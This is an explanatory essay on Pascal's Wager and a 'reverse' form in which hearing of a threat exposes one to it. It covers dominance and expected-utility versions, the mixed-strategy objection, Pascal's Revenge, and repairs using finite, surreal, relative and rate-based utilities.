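# Pascal's Wager and its reverse form: should unverifiable threats of infinite punishment change what one does?

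## What does Pascal's Wager say?

Pascal's Wager is an argument for living as though God exists. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) held that reason cannot settle whether there is a God, but that a person should bet on God anyway, because this risks something finite for a chance at something infinite. The argument is in his notes for a defence of Christianity, which he died before finishing. Editors published the notes in 1670 as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts").

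Pascal argues in the Wager that it is advantageous to believe in God, whereas earlier philosophers such as Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes tried to prove that God exists. The philosopher Michael Martin (1983), in *Pascal’s Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, distinguishes evidential reasons, which make a claim more probable, from beneficial reasons, which make believing the claim advantageous. Pascal offers a beneficial reason, which a person can accept without becoming any more confident that God exists.

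Because the argument does not rest on evidence, it is easy to apply to other subjects. Anyone who describes an infinite reward or punishment that nobody can rule out can ask for money, obedience or worship on the same grounds. In the reverse form of the Wager, the threat falls only on people who have heard of it, so it seems safer not to inquire. A few ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose without knowing all the facts, make both forms precise.

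### Decision theory in one coin bet

A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a claim. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, describes it as confidence on a scale from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A *utility* is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing. A *decision table* lists the possible acts as rows and the possible states of the world as columns, with a utility in each cell.

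Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use a bet on a fair coin to show how these combine. The chooser wins $10 on heads, loses $1 on tails, and neither gains nor loses by declining. Suppose that each dollar is worth the same to the chooser, so that dollars can serve as utilities.

| | Heads (credence 0.5) | Tails (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
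| Decline the bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining has an expected utility of 0. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the chooser should take the bet, even though it has a 50% chance of losing a dollar.

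Sometimes a choice is clear without any probabilities. Suppose the other party waives the $1 charge on tails. Taking the bet then pays $10 or nothing, and declining pays nothing either way, so the chooser does not need to know whether the coin is fair. One act *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It *superdominates* the other if, in addition, its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best. Taking the free bet superdominates declining it, because its worst outcome, winning nothing, is as good as the best outcome of declining.

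Superdominance, the stronger test, matters when an act can influence which state comes about. A lazy student may reason that not studying dominates because, whether they pass or fail, they are better off having skipped a week of study. This reasoning fails because studying changes the chance of passing. Superdominance avoids the mistake because it requires even the worst result of one act to be at least as good as the best result of the other.

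### Four arguments in one fragment

The Wager occupies a single fragment headed "Infinite—nothing". It is number 233 in W. F. Trotter's English translation, and the notes to a German translation, Pascal's *Das Fragment ‘Infini rien’*, list it as 418 in the Lafuma edition and 680 in the Sellier edition. The philosopher Ian Hacking described the manuscript as two pieces of paper with handwriting running in all directions, full of erasures and afterthoughts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, Hájek finds four arguments in the fragment, and people usually mean the third when they refer to Pascal's Wager.

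Pascal begins his argument in *Pensées* with infinity. Adding one to the infinite changes nothing, he writes, and we can know that there is an infinite without knowing its nature. God is even further from our understanding, so reason cannot decide whether God exists. He compares the question to a coin that will come down heads or tails at the far end of an infinite distance. An imaginary opponent replies that the sensible choice is then not to bet at all. Pascal answers, "Yes; but you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked." He counts putting the question off as a bet, because a person who does so is still living either with belief or without it.

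**Dominance.** Having argued that his opponent must bet, Pascal compares the outcomes: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." The Stanford entry, following the philosopher Edward McClennen, sets out the argument as follows.

| | If God exists | If God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | All is gained | The status quo |
| Wagering against God | Misery | The status quo |

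Wagering for God superdominates here, because its worst outcome, the status quo, is also the best outcome of wagering against God. This argument does not depend on probabilities. But it has a gap for anyone who is certain that there is no God, because the two acts differ in outcome only if God exists. (The free coin bet is likewise worth nothing to someone certain of tails.) Hájek goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, where he reports his own later argument that superdominance may be too weak to make an act rationally required.

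The opponent in the fragment raises a different objection: "I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life requires giving things up, and if God does not exist, the believer has given them up for nothing. Pascal has already conceded part of this, because he lists "the true" among the things one can lose. If the lower right-hand cell is even slightly better than the upper right-hand one, wagering for God no longer dominates, and the argument needs probabilities.

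Pascal now supposes that gain and loss are equally likely and that the stake is one life. He says that one might still play for a prize of two lives, and that refusing to play for three would be imprudent. After subtracting the stake, the expected gain is zero when the prize is two lives and half a life when it is three.

| | God exists (credence 1/2) | God does not exist (credence 1/2) | Expected utility |
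|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for a prize of two lives | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wager for a prize of three lives | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Wager for an eternity of happy life | ∞ | −1 | ∞ |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 50% chance of winning, the bet breaks even if the prize is two lives and is worth half a life more than refusing if the prize is three. The actual prize is eternal life, so the case for betting is stronger still.

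The weak point is the credence of one half, which Hacking called a "monstrous premiss". Ignorance alone does not justify it. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but that does not make its chance of winning one half. The philosopher Thomas Morris defends the figure for a person who finds the evidence on both sides evenly balanced. Some people are in that position, but on this defence the argument does not apply to anyone whose evidence tilts against God's existence.

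**Any positive probability.** Pascal sees that the half is doing no work. With an infinite prize, he writes, it is enough that there be "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". This is the Wager proper, and modern philosophers state it with three premises:

1. Either God exists or God does not, and a person can wager for God or against God. The utilities are those in the table below, where f1, f2 and f3 may be any finite numbers.
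2. Rationality requires a credence in God's existence, p, that is greater than zero and not infinitely small.
3. Rationality requires the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

| | God exists (credence p) | God does not exist (credence 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

The expected utilities follow:

E(wager for God) = ∞·p + f1(1 − p) = ∞

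E(wager against God) = f2·p + f3(1 − p), which is finite.

The conclusion is that rationality requires wagering for God. A finite reward might not support this conclusion. At a credence of one in a million, a reward of a million units adds only one unit of expected utility, which a pleasant enough life without religion would outweigh. But an infinite reward multiplied by any positive p is still infinite, so what the believer gives up no longer matters, which answers the opponent's worry about wagering too much.

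Pascal also states the rule he is relying on. Every gambler, he observes, stakes something certain for something uncertain, and the bet is reasonable if the ratio of the stake to the gain equals the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Hájek expresses this in algebra. Let a gamble pay W with probability P, and let f be the fair price of a ticket. The stake is f and the net gain is W − f, so Pascal's rule is f/(W − f) = P/(1 − P), which simplifies to f = P·W, the expected utility. The coin bet amounts to paying $1 for an even chance of $11. Its fair price is $5.50, which exceeds the $1 paid by $4.50, matching the figure in the first table. This rule is a large part of the fragment's historical interest, and it gave Hacking good grounds for calling the Wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

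A few lines later, Pascal again refers to equal risks, although he has just shown that the argument does not need them.

Each premise has its critics. Premise 1 has only two columns, which leaves no room for a rival god who rewards something else. Premise 3 settles what to do only if one act has the highest expected utility, but tossing a coin over whether to wager also has infinite expected utility. Premise 2 limits whom the argument applies to. A strict atheist with p = 0 compares only f1 and f3, and Pascal gives no reason in the third argument to think that f1 is larger. Someone might also decline to have any credence at all. Pascal's own words encourage this, because if reason can decide nothing, even a credence of one half seems to claim evidence that nobody has. The third argument does not apply to such a person, but the first still does, since it needs no probabilities. The formula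 also assumes that God's existence is independent of the bet, which is harmless. If a God who exists might help people to wager, p would differ between the rows, but the result would be the same as long as p in the upper row was above zero.

**Gain in this life.** Pascal ends the fragment by claiming that the person who wagers for God will gain even before death, which would make all the arithmetic unnecessary. That person, he says, will be honest, humble, grateful and generous, and will lose only "poisonous pleasures".

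| | If God exists | If God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | All is gained (ranked first) | A better life on earth (ranked second) |
| Wagering against God | Misery (ranked last) | An ordinary life on earth (ranked third) |

Now the worst result of wagering for God is strictly better than the best result of wagering against. Hájek calls this relation "superduperdominance". The argument is valid whatever a person's credence in God, and applies even to someone who thinks God impossible. It depends entirely on the right-hand column, and so on whether religious people in fact live better lives. Martin lists burdens that Pascal leaves out, including long hours of ritual, tithes and penances. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* cites the philosopher Paul Saka, who reports that some studies find that religious belief raises well-being for individuals and lowers it for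 societies. Such mixed evidence cannot support a claim about every person who might take the bet.

Pascal contributed the explicit calculation, but similar reasoning appeared before him. The Christian apologist Arnobius, who died around 330, argued that of two uncertain things it is more rational to believe the one that carries some hope. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali reasoned similarly, and the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond and the English theologian William Chillingworth published close parallels in 1637 and 1638. In *The Buddha's Lucky Throw and Pascal's Wager*, Finnigan concludes that an even older Buddhist argument for accepting karma and rebirth anticipates two of Pascal's versions of the wager, though not the canonical third.

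### Betting on God without believing

Pascal's opponent eventually accepts the whole calculation but still cannot comply: "[I] am so made that I cannot believe." Nobody can adopt a belief merely because they would benefit from having it. For example, an offer of $1,000 would not make anyone believe that the sky is green.

Pascal agrees that people cannot believe at will. He attributes the difficulty to the passions, since the argument has by now given the opponent reason to believe. He advises the opponent to imitate people who once had the same difficulty and overcame it. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. In time, Pascal says, this "will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness". The French for the last part is blunter, as *vous abêtira* literally means "will make you a beast".

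So the act in the upper row of the table is a way of living. The Stanford entry describes it as a commitment that lasts until death, so wagering only briefly or occasionally doesn't count. Jackson distinguishes a doxastic wager, in which one believes or takes steps towards believing, from an acceptance wager, in which one prays, goes to church and makes the commitment whether or not one comes to believe. Pascal advises starting with an acceptance wager, with the aim of reaching a doxastic one.

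Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, thinks the objection that people cannot believe at will proves little. People cannot get to school just by deciding to, either. They have to wake up, dress and walk, and they may still not arrive. He adds that if prayer really does bring people into contact with God, an agnostic's attempt to believe is most likely to succeed in the case where success matters. Even if nobody could change their beliefs, the table could still correctly show who is better off.

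These replies work for people who try to believe and succeed, but they do not address those who attend mass all their lives and never come to believe. A defender of Pascal can say that God would reward the sincere attempt. That may be true, but it is a further assumption about what God rewards, and Pascal begins the fragment by saying that we cannot know God's nature.

Another question is whether people ought to make themselves believe in this way. The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that believing on insufficient evidence harms society because it spreads credulity. Others object to deliberately dulling one's own judgement. These objections do not dispute the arithmetic, but they imply that even if rationality, in the sense of maximising expected utility, requires the wager, it does not follow that a person should make it all things considered.

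### Is the loss infinite?

The tables so far have been vague about what happens to a person who wagers against God if God exists. The first lists this outcome as "misery", and the third as a finite number, f2. It is the most important outcome for a study of threats, and Pascal's readers assign it different values.

Martin assigns infinite torment to unbelief if God exists, which gives unbelief an expected utility of minus infinity. Saka's tables do the same, as does the simplest version of the argument in Jackson's chapter. According to the Stanford entry, Howard Sobel's *Pascalian wagers* (1996) instead takes the misery to be finite.

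Most of the textual case for Sobel's reading comes from the preamble to the fragment, where Pascal writes that God's "justice to the outcast is less vast" than his mercy towards the elect. Hájek and Jackson find that hard to reconcile with an infinite punishment standing opposite an infinite reward. The line is not conclusive, because Pascal calls God's justice "vast like His compassion" in the sentence just before it, and he does not say how much less vast justice to the outcast is. But the calculation also supports Sobel's reading. Pascal counts the life one stakes and the life one may win but never a punishment, and the word "hell" does not occur in Trotter's translation of the fragment.

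In another passage of the *Pensées*, which appears in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, a set of philosophy readings, Pascal warns that death will soon leave us "for ever either annihilated or unhappy". Endless unhappiness is an unlimited loss for anyone who minds each day of it equally, so Pascal probably did believe in such a loss. But he was wary of using it to persuade. In *Section 3* of the same work, he says that to instil religion "by force and threats" is to instil terror instead. Most likely, then, the Wager as he wrote it relies on a promise, and later readers added the infinite punishment, with some support from his other notes.

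The addition changes the kind of argument it is, as the possible versions show when they stand side by side.

| Version | Wager for God, and God exists | Wager against God, and God exists | Expected utility of wagering for God | Expected utility of wagering against God |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only (Sobel) | ∞ | finite | ∞ | finite |
| Promise and threat (Martin) | ∞ | −∞ | ∞ | −∞ |
| Threat only | finite | −∞ | finite | −∞ |

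Jackson points out that the conclusion needs only heaven or hell, not both, since minus infinity is below every finite number just as infinity is above every finite number. By Pascal's arithmetic, the bottom row therefore supports the conclusion as well as the top row does. Without its religious content, the bottom-row argument becomes what the discussion below calls the *wager form*, the argument that one should comply with a demand because refusing risks an infinite or enormous loss.

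The two rows nonetheless describe different situations. Someone who turns down a promise goes on with an ordinary life and may miss something wonderful, while someone who defies a threat may end up far worse off than if nobody had made it. A threat can also benefit whoever makes it, which gives people a motive to invent one. Pascal's text addresses none of this, and a defence of giving in to threats can take little from it beyond the multiplication.

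### The reverse wager

Several arguments that philosophers describe as reversing the Wager have little to do with ignorance. Martin's is the best known. He imagines a Perverse Master, who torments forever anyone who believes in a supernatural being and gives infinite bliss to anyone who believes in none. Saka describes a milder figure, the Professor's God, who rewards people for staying sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who took up theism out of self-interest. Both are rival gods who make unbelief the winning bet, but neither punishes knowledge. An atheist who has read every theologian fares just as well under the Perverse Master as one who has never heard of a god.

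A *reverse wager*, as used here, is a choice in which learning about a threat exposes a person to it, so that ignorance looks safer than inquiry. Pascal's readers have to wager whether they like it or not, whereas people who have not heard of the threat in a reverse wager are not yet subject to it. The choice is between finding out about the threat and leaving the matter alone. If the threat is real, a person who finds out must comply or suffer, while a person who does not find out keeps the status quo. If the threat is empty, both keep the status quo, except that one has gone to the trouble of inquiring. Given these outcomes, ignorance superdominates inquiry by the same reasoning as in Pascal's first argument, provided that the ignorant really are exempt and that knowing brings no benefit of its own.

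## Can infinite stakes guide a choice at all?

The Wager works for any positive credence in God, because infinity multiplied by any positive finite number is still infinite. But the same rule gives infinite expected utility to many acts that Pascal would never have recommended, which may defeat the argument even for someone who accepts all its premises.

### Wagering for God if a six comes up

Suppose that a person has a credence of 0.1 in God. An ordinary life without religion is worth 10 units to them if there is no God, and the other two finite outcomes in the Wager's table are worth 0. Then:

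E(wager for God) = (∞ × 0.1) + (0 × 0.9) = ∞

E(wager against God) = (0 × 0.1) + (10 × 0.9) = 9

This person could also roll a die, wager for God if it lands on six, and wager against God otherwise:

E(roll the die) = (1/6 × ∞) + (5/6 × 9) = ∞ + 7.5 = ∞

A plan like this, which leaves the choice of act to chance, is a *mixed strategy*. The philosopher Antony Duff raised the problem in 1986, and *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) developed it into a general objection. Any positive chance of wagering for God gives the plan infinite expected utility, so a coin or a lottery ticket would work as well as a die. The Wager's third premise requires the act with the highest expected utility when there is one. Here many acts tie for the highest, so the argument is invalid, because a person can accept every premise without having to wager for God.

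Hájek disputes the answer that Pascal's table was missing rows for mixed strategies. Decision theorists, he says, never list mixed strategies in a table, since there are uncountably many of them, but treat them as available whenever the pure acts are. He adds that it may not matter much whether Pascal's argument is invalid or has a false premise, because it fails either way.

The tie also includes acts that aren't deliberate gambles. Someone who ignores the Wager and goes for a beer might still end up wagering for God one day. If they give that any positive credence, going for a beer has infinite expected utility too. Hájek thinks that even a devil worshipper should allow some chance of ending up on God's side. He appeals to regularity, the principle that only contradictions should get zero credence. Wagering for God some day is not a contradiction, so under regularity every act carries some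 chance of it. The objection still works without regularity if the person admits that they might convert.

A natural response is to break the tie by probability. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that when expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the act most likely to win the prize. *Common objections to Pascal’s wager* (2012) gives the same answer to the die: if rolling it makes heaven less likely than some other act does, the other act is better. Some philosophers use the same rule to choose among rival gods. The rule is hard to dispute in the case of the die, but Pascal never states it, and Roy Sorensen objects that it is ad hoc because it lacks the foundations that support maximising expected utility. Hájek and Jackson add that it changes the options. If the aim is to make wagering for God as likely as possible, it is unclear whether the best option is to try, to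 intend, or something else, and none of these was a row in the original table.

### Rolling again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends Pascal without adding a rule. He argues that people face the choice more than once. Before the roll, the strategy of wagering for God only if a die lands on six has infinite expected utility. If the die lands on three, the person is still an unbeliever and faces the same choice, so it is rational to roll again for the same reason as before. The chance of avoiding a six is about 16% over ten rolls and about 1% over 25, and it goes to zero as the rolls continue. Since the person can expect to roll a six eventually, they may as well wager for God now.

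Hájek anticipated something like this in an endnote, saying that the losing roll makes no difference because whatever one does next still has infinite expectation. Monton thinks this is a mistake. He compares the die to a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500, which is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it loses. Once the die has landed on three, it too no longer offers any chance of salvation.

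Monton is right about the die, but Hájek's endnote covers whatever the person does next. Even going for a beer leaves a small chance of conversion. Monton concedes this at the end of his paper, where he says his argument provides no incentive to try for people who might come to believe without trying. He also raises a new difficulty for Pascal, the delayed strategy, in which someone decides to stay an atheist for 50 years and then wager for God. This plan has infinite expected utility as long as they have some chance of living that long, and there is no losing roll in the meantime to make them reconsider.

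In 2012 Robertson replied that rolling again does not always lead to God, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Wager. Suppose that the first die has 4 sides, the second 9, the third 16, and the *n*th (*n* + 1)², and that only one side of each die means wagering for God. Every roll has a positive chance of success, so every roll has infinite expected utility. But the chances shrink quickly. The probability of having had no success is 3/4 after one roll, 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 after two, and 5/8 after three. After *n* rolls it is (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)), which approaches 1/2. A person could keep rolling for ever, choosing an act of infinite expected utility every time, and have only an even chance of ever wagering for God.

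Easwaran and Monton answered in the same year that an infinite sequence of rolls can fit into a short time if each roll is quicker than the one before. When the sequence is over, the person still has to decide what to do next, and by Monton's reasoning they should roll again. Time contains uncountably many instants, more than any sequence can list. Easwaran and Monton proved that a person who rolls at uncountably many of them, with some positive chance of success each time, will wager for God with probability 1. Uncountably many positive chances cannot all shrink toward zero as Robertson's do, because infinitely many of them must exceed some fixed number, such as one in a thousand. Those rolls work like endless rolls of one ordinary die, so at least one will succeed with probability 1.

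Easwaran and Monton admit that nobody can roll a die uncountably many times, but they maintain that people should do what an idealised version of themselves would end up doing. This substantial assumption is not among the Wager's three premises. The premises also do not guarantee that a person will face the choice again. Someone might decide with a single roll and arrange never to reconsider, and at the moment of deciding, that plan would have as much expected utility as any other.

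Hájek extended the objection again in 2024, in work that he and Jackson summarise. Someone still deliberating about the Wager with some credence that they will end up wagering for God already has infinite expected utility, so they may as well keep deliberating. Some philosophers hold that a person cannot rationally assign credences to their own acts while choosing among them, which would make the expected utility of deliberating undefined. Hájek rejects this view but argues that it would not help Pascal, because an infinite quantity does not exceed an undefined one.

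### Infinite punishment and Pascal's Revenge

So far the only infinite outcome has been a reward. If infinite punishments are also possible, some acts have no expected utility. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) illustrates this with six coin flips.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Chance of heads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity or nothing | ∞ | 0 | 0.5 | ∞ |
| Infinity or a gain | ∞ | 10,000 | 0.5 | ∞ |
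| Infinity or a loss | ∞ | −10,000 | 0.5 | ∞ |
| Heaven or hell, fair coin | ∞ | −∞ | 0.5 | undefined |
| Heaven or hell, heads likely | ∞ | −∞ | 0.9 | undefined |
| Heaven or hell, heads unlikely | ∞ | −∞ | 0.1 | undefined |

The first three gambles tie, although anyone would rather gain 10,000 on tails than lose 10,000. In the other three, the sum is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. If we set it to zero, subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0. So expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer a 90% chance of heaven and a 10% chance of hell to the reverse.

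The same arithmetic weakens a pure threat, in which complying has a finite utility and defying has a utility of −∞. A person who resolves to comply may later lapse, or may have misunderstood the demand. If they give this any positive credence, complying has an expected utility of −∞, the same as defying. Staying ignorant of the threat in a reverse wager has the same problem, because someone who avoids a threat may still hear of it by accident. The superdominance argument for ignorance holds only if the ignorant are safe. To single out one act by appeal to infinite punishment, one therefore has to assume that the act removes the danger completely.

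Hájek argues in the Stanford entry that avoiding these problems by rejecting the Wager is harder than it looks. Someone who thinks the Wager's premises are almost certainly false may still allow a one-in-a-billion chance that they are all true. If they are true, then by the mixed-strategy objection every act has infinite expected utility. One billionth of infinity is still infinity, so every act has infinite expected utility for the doubter too. If the doubter also allows a small chance of an infinite punishment, their expected utilities become ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so they cannot evaluate any act. Hájek calls this *Pascal's Revenge*, and it affects everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch, as much as the choice of religion.

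People do choose lunch for good reasons, so something in the reasoning must be wrong. In his 2003 paper, Hájek treats the tie among all acts as a refutation either of using infinite utilities "naively" in decision theory or of decision theory itself. It is much easier to give up the naive use of infinite utilities. The tie is enough to defeat a simple version of the wager, in which someone multiplies a small credence by ∞ and considers the matter settled, because the same arithmetic makes every other act equally good or equally impossible to assess.

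### Repairing the arithmetic

The Wager relies on expected utility theory, whose usual axioms rule out infinite utilities. Under the *continuity* axiom, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Suppose A is salvation, with infinite utility, B is $1 and C is nothing. A gamble with any positive chance of salvation is better than $1, and a gamble with no chance is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good as $1, which violates the axiom.

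The axiom may be wrong, however, because in some cases it seems rational to rank infinite prospects. Jackson and Rogers describe two in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*. In the first, a person can choose between an eternity of mild contentment and an eternity as joyful as the best day of their life. In the second, two heavens are equally pleasant, but the probability of reaching one is 0.999999 and the probability of reaching the other is 0.000001. Almost everyone would choose the joyful eternity and the likelier heaven. If the axiom is wrong, the mixed-strategy objection exposes a fault in the mathematics of ∞ and leaves room for a better version.

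Hájek sets two requirements for such a version. The value of salvation must be large enough to override everything else at any relevant credence, and a smaller chance of salvation must be worth less than a larger one. For the person with a credence of 0.1, two of the proposals give the following expected utilities.

| Act | Salvation worth ∞ | Salvation worth 1,000 | Salvation worth ω |
|---|---|---|---|
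| Wager for God | ∞ | 100 | 0.1ω |
| Wager only if the die lands on six | ∞ | about 24.2 | ω/60 + 7.5 |
| Wager against God | 9 | 9 | 9 |

**Very large finite values.** The simplest repair, shown in the middle column, is to make the value of salvation finite. A sixth of 100 is less than 100, so the die is the worse option, and ordinary decision theory applies with its axioms unchanged. But a prize of 1,000 would not persuade someone with a credence of one in a million, for whom salvation would have to be worth nearly 10 million. Hájek's solution is to consider everyone who will ever live and has a positive credence in God that is not infinitely small. There are finitely many such people, so one of them has the lowest credence, and some finite prize is large enough even for that person. An argument can therefore have Pascal's reach without infinity, but only if somebody adjusts the value of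 salvation to fit the most sceptical member of the audience, and nothing about heaven explains why its value should be that number. Some defenders of finite wagers accept a narrower audience instead. The philosopher Michael Rota, for example, addresses people whose credence in Christianity is at least one half. Enormous finite values also cause problems when credences are tiny, and some philosophers deny that utility can grow without limit.

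**Utility ratios.** Bartha (2007), in *Taking stock of infinite value*, stops giving each outcome a number of its own and uses relative utilities instead. Hájek and Jackson state his basic quantity as follows, where A and B are the options to be compared and Z is a base point:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

With finite values, if A is worth 30, B is worth 50 and Z is worth 10, the ratio of A to B measured from Z is 20/40, or one half. Because the ratio itself is basic, one need not calculate ∞/∞ first. Measured from the status quo, a half chance of salvation is worth half as much as certain salvation. Wagering for God outright is six times as good as wagering only if a die lands on a particular number, and a ratio above 1 means that one should prefer the outright wager. This gives Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule the foundation that Sorensen found missing. But it requires giving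 up premise 3, since the rule is no longer to maximise expected utility as a single number. It also requires a base point, because no outcome is bad enough to serve as a natural zero.

**Surreal numbers.** Chen and Rubio keep expected utility but replace ∞ with an infinite surreal number. The mathematician John Conway built the surreal numbers in stages, placing each new number between a set of smaller ones and a set of larger ones. The first infinite one, ω, is the simplest number greater than 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ordinary arithmetic applies to it, so ω − 1 is less than ω, ω/2 is less than ω − 1, and ω − ω is exactly 0. The surreal numbers also include *infinitesimals*, such as 1/ω, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

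With ω in place of ∞, the coin flips fall into the right order. The first three come to 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the chance of an extra 10,000 counts in favour of a gamble and the risk of losing 10,000 counts against it. The heaven-or-hell gambles come to:

Fair coin: 0.5ω − 0.5ω = 0

Heads likely: 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω

Heads unlikely: 0.1ω − 0.9ω = −0.8ω

Chen and Rubio prove that surreal utilities can represent a person's preferences if those preferences are complete and consistent in the usual ways and satisfy a version of continuity that allows surreal probabilities. They also explain why large finite utilities can't always replace infinite ones. A believer might think one god somewhat likelier than another and refuse to switch to the other for any sum of money. If salvation had a finite value, and extra money were worth as much to her however much she had, some sum would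 make her switch.

Their theory covers only problems with finitely many possible states of the world. It also loses part of the Wager's appeal, because once a table contains more than one infinite outcome, the best act depends on a person's credences, and the argument no longer offers a way to choose without weighing the evidence. In *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, Herzberg (2011) makes a similar repair with the hyperreals, another number system that includes infinite and infinitesimal quantities.

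**Comparing rates over time.** Jackson and Rogers avoid unusual numbers. They assume that a finite being can experience only a finite amount of happiness in a moment, so an eternal reward is infinite only because it lasts forever. To compare two rewards, they multiply each one's happiness per year by its credence and find the ratio the totals approach as the number of years grows. One unit a day compared with 100 gives a ratio of 1:100 over any length of time. Rolling the die is worse here too, because it divides the credence by six.

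In Jackson and Rogers's example, a man named Peter divides his credence among eight worldviews. Atheism ranks first after 100 years. After 100 trillion years, the leader is a simplified Buddhism with a credence of 0.1 and an afterlife of exactly that length. In the limit, both rank below views with a credence of only 0.03, because the rewards and punishments in those views never end. The method does not work for an afterlife in which happiness varies forever without any pattern. Jackson and Rogers do not think this is a serious problem, since it is unclear how anyone should rank such an afterlife.

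Peter's case also shows what the infinite repairs have in common. They restore an order among acts, but whenever two acts differ in the infinite part of the sum, that part decides which is better. If a sandwich gives someone a one-in-a-trillion better chance of salvation than soup does, it is better by ω divided by a trillion, which is more than any pleasure the soup could provide. Jackson and Rogers accept this, holding that finite consequences matter only when the infinite ones balance. The repairs make it possible to choose a lunch, which Pascal's Revenge had prevented, but the choice depends almost entirely on the chance of salvation.

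### Hájek's dilemma

In 2003, Hájek considered several of these repairs, including surreal and finite values. He found that they produced valid arguments but did not accept them as versions of Pascal's Wager. Pascal had written that adding to the infinite changes nothing and that the winner gains all. Hájek concluded from these remarks that salvation must be the best thing possible, so nothing added to it can improve it.

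If neither addition nor multiplication by a probability changes the value of salvation, as with ∞, then letting a die decide whether to believe is as good as believing outright, and the argument is invalid. If both operations change it, as with ω, the argument is valid, but salvation is not the best thing possible, since ω + 1 is larger and ω² is ω times as large. Pascal needs a value that shrinks when multiplied by one sixth but does not grow when something is added to it. In 2003 Hájek saw no prospect of finding such a value.

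Hájek considered whether people might have a saturation point, beyond which more happiness makes no difference to them. Salvation could then have a finite value and still be the most that anyone could enjoy. But one could ask why God did not create people with a greater capacity, and the problem would return. Others think it is too strong to demand that salvation be unsurpassable. Rota suggests that it need only be the best thing possible for humans as they are, and the philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers points out that a scale can include a larger number without any reward corresponding to it. Jackson and Rogers would sooner give up the claim that salvation is unsurpassable than the preference for a 90% chance of it over a 10% chance. In a footnote, Chen and Rubio credit Herzberg with a hyperreal model that has both properties Hájek thought incompatible.

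Hájek later became more optimistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, his 2018 paper presents further versions that appear to be valid, including one in which salvation is again worth ∞, so that nothing can improve on it, and damnation is worth −∞. This may help because rolling a die now mixes a chance of ∞ with a chance of −∞, so its expected utility is undefined and no longer ties with that of wagering outright. The argument still needs a further rule that ranks an infinite value above an undefined one, and the −∞ version fits poorly with Pascal's remark about God's justice to the outcast. The 2018 paper also uses Bartha's decision theory to make the Wager valid.

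The dilemma is mainly a problem for Pascal's theology, which someone making threats does not share. A punishment of −ω can outweigh every finite consideration without being the worst punishment conceivable. The surreal repair therefore works for threats without the theological problem it creates for heaven, so a person who wants to dismiss an infinite threat needs some other reason.

### Zero, infinitesimal and missing credences

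That reason might lie in the credence. By the usual convention, 0 × ∞ = 0, so someone with a credence of exactly zero in a threat can ignore it, however terrible it is. This also prevents Pascal's Revenge, provided the person gives zero credence to every other source of infinite value.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a credence is rational. A person who starts at zero and updates on evidence in the standard way will remain at zero whatever they learn. They should also be willing to accept bets they can lose but cannot win. If their credence in a stranger's threat is zero, one such bet pays nothing if the threat is empty and costs them everything they own if it is real. In defence of zero credences, Hájek and Jackson note that the standard mathematics of probability assigns zero to some things that can happen. The probability that a radium atom will decay at exactly noon is zero,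 although it might do so. A credence of zero therefore need not mean complete certainty, but a defender of zero credence would still have to show that a god or a threat is like a single instant in a continuous stretch of time.

An infinitesimal credence is less dogmatic. If salvation is worth ω and a person's credence in God is 1/ω, the product is 1, which the ordinary pleasures of life can outweigh. One motive for such a credence is that there may be infinitely many possible gods, with no reason to favour any of them. Chen and Rubio suggest that a person might show an infinitesimal credence in winning a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets by accepting a free ticket but refusing to pay even a cent for one. But an infinitesimal credence helps only if it is small enough relative to the stakes. A credence of 1/√ω in a prize of ω still gives √ω, which is infinite, and a credence of 1/ω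 in a punishment of −ω² gives −ω. Anyone who can describe a threat can describe a larger one, so an infinitesimal credence that does not fall as the threats grow provides only temporary protection. Hájek also finds it plausible that no human being has infinitesimal credences.

Many people would say instead that their credence is vague. Hájek argued in 2000 that if a person may rationally have a credence spread over a range that includes zero, the Wager fails for that person. The philosopher Susanna Rinard replies that if God's existence is neither necessary nor impossible, the whole range must lie above zero. The bottom of the range might still be infinitesimal, which would bring back the difficulty of matching credence to stakes.

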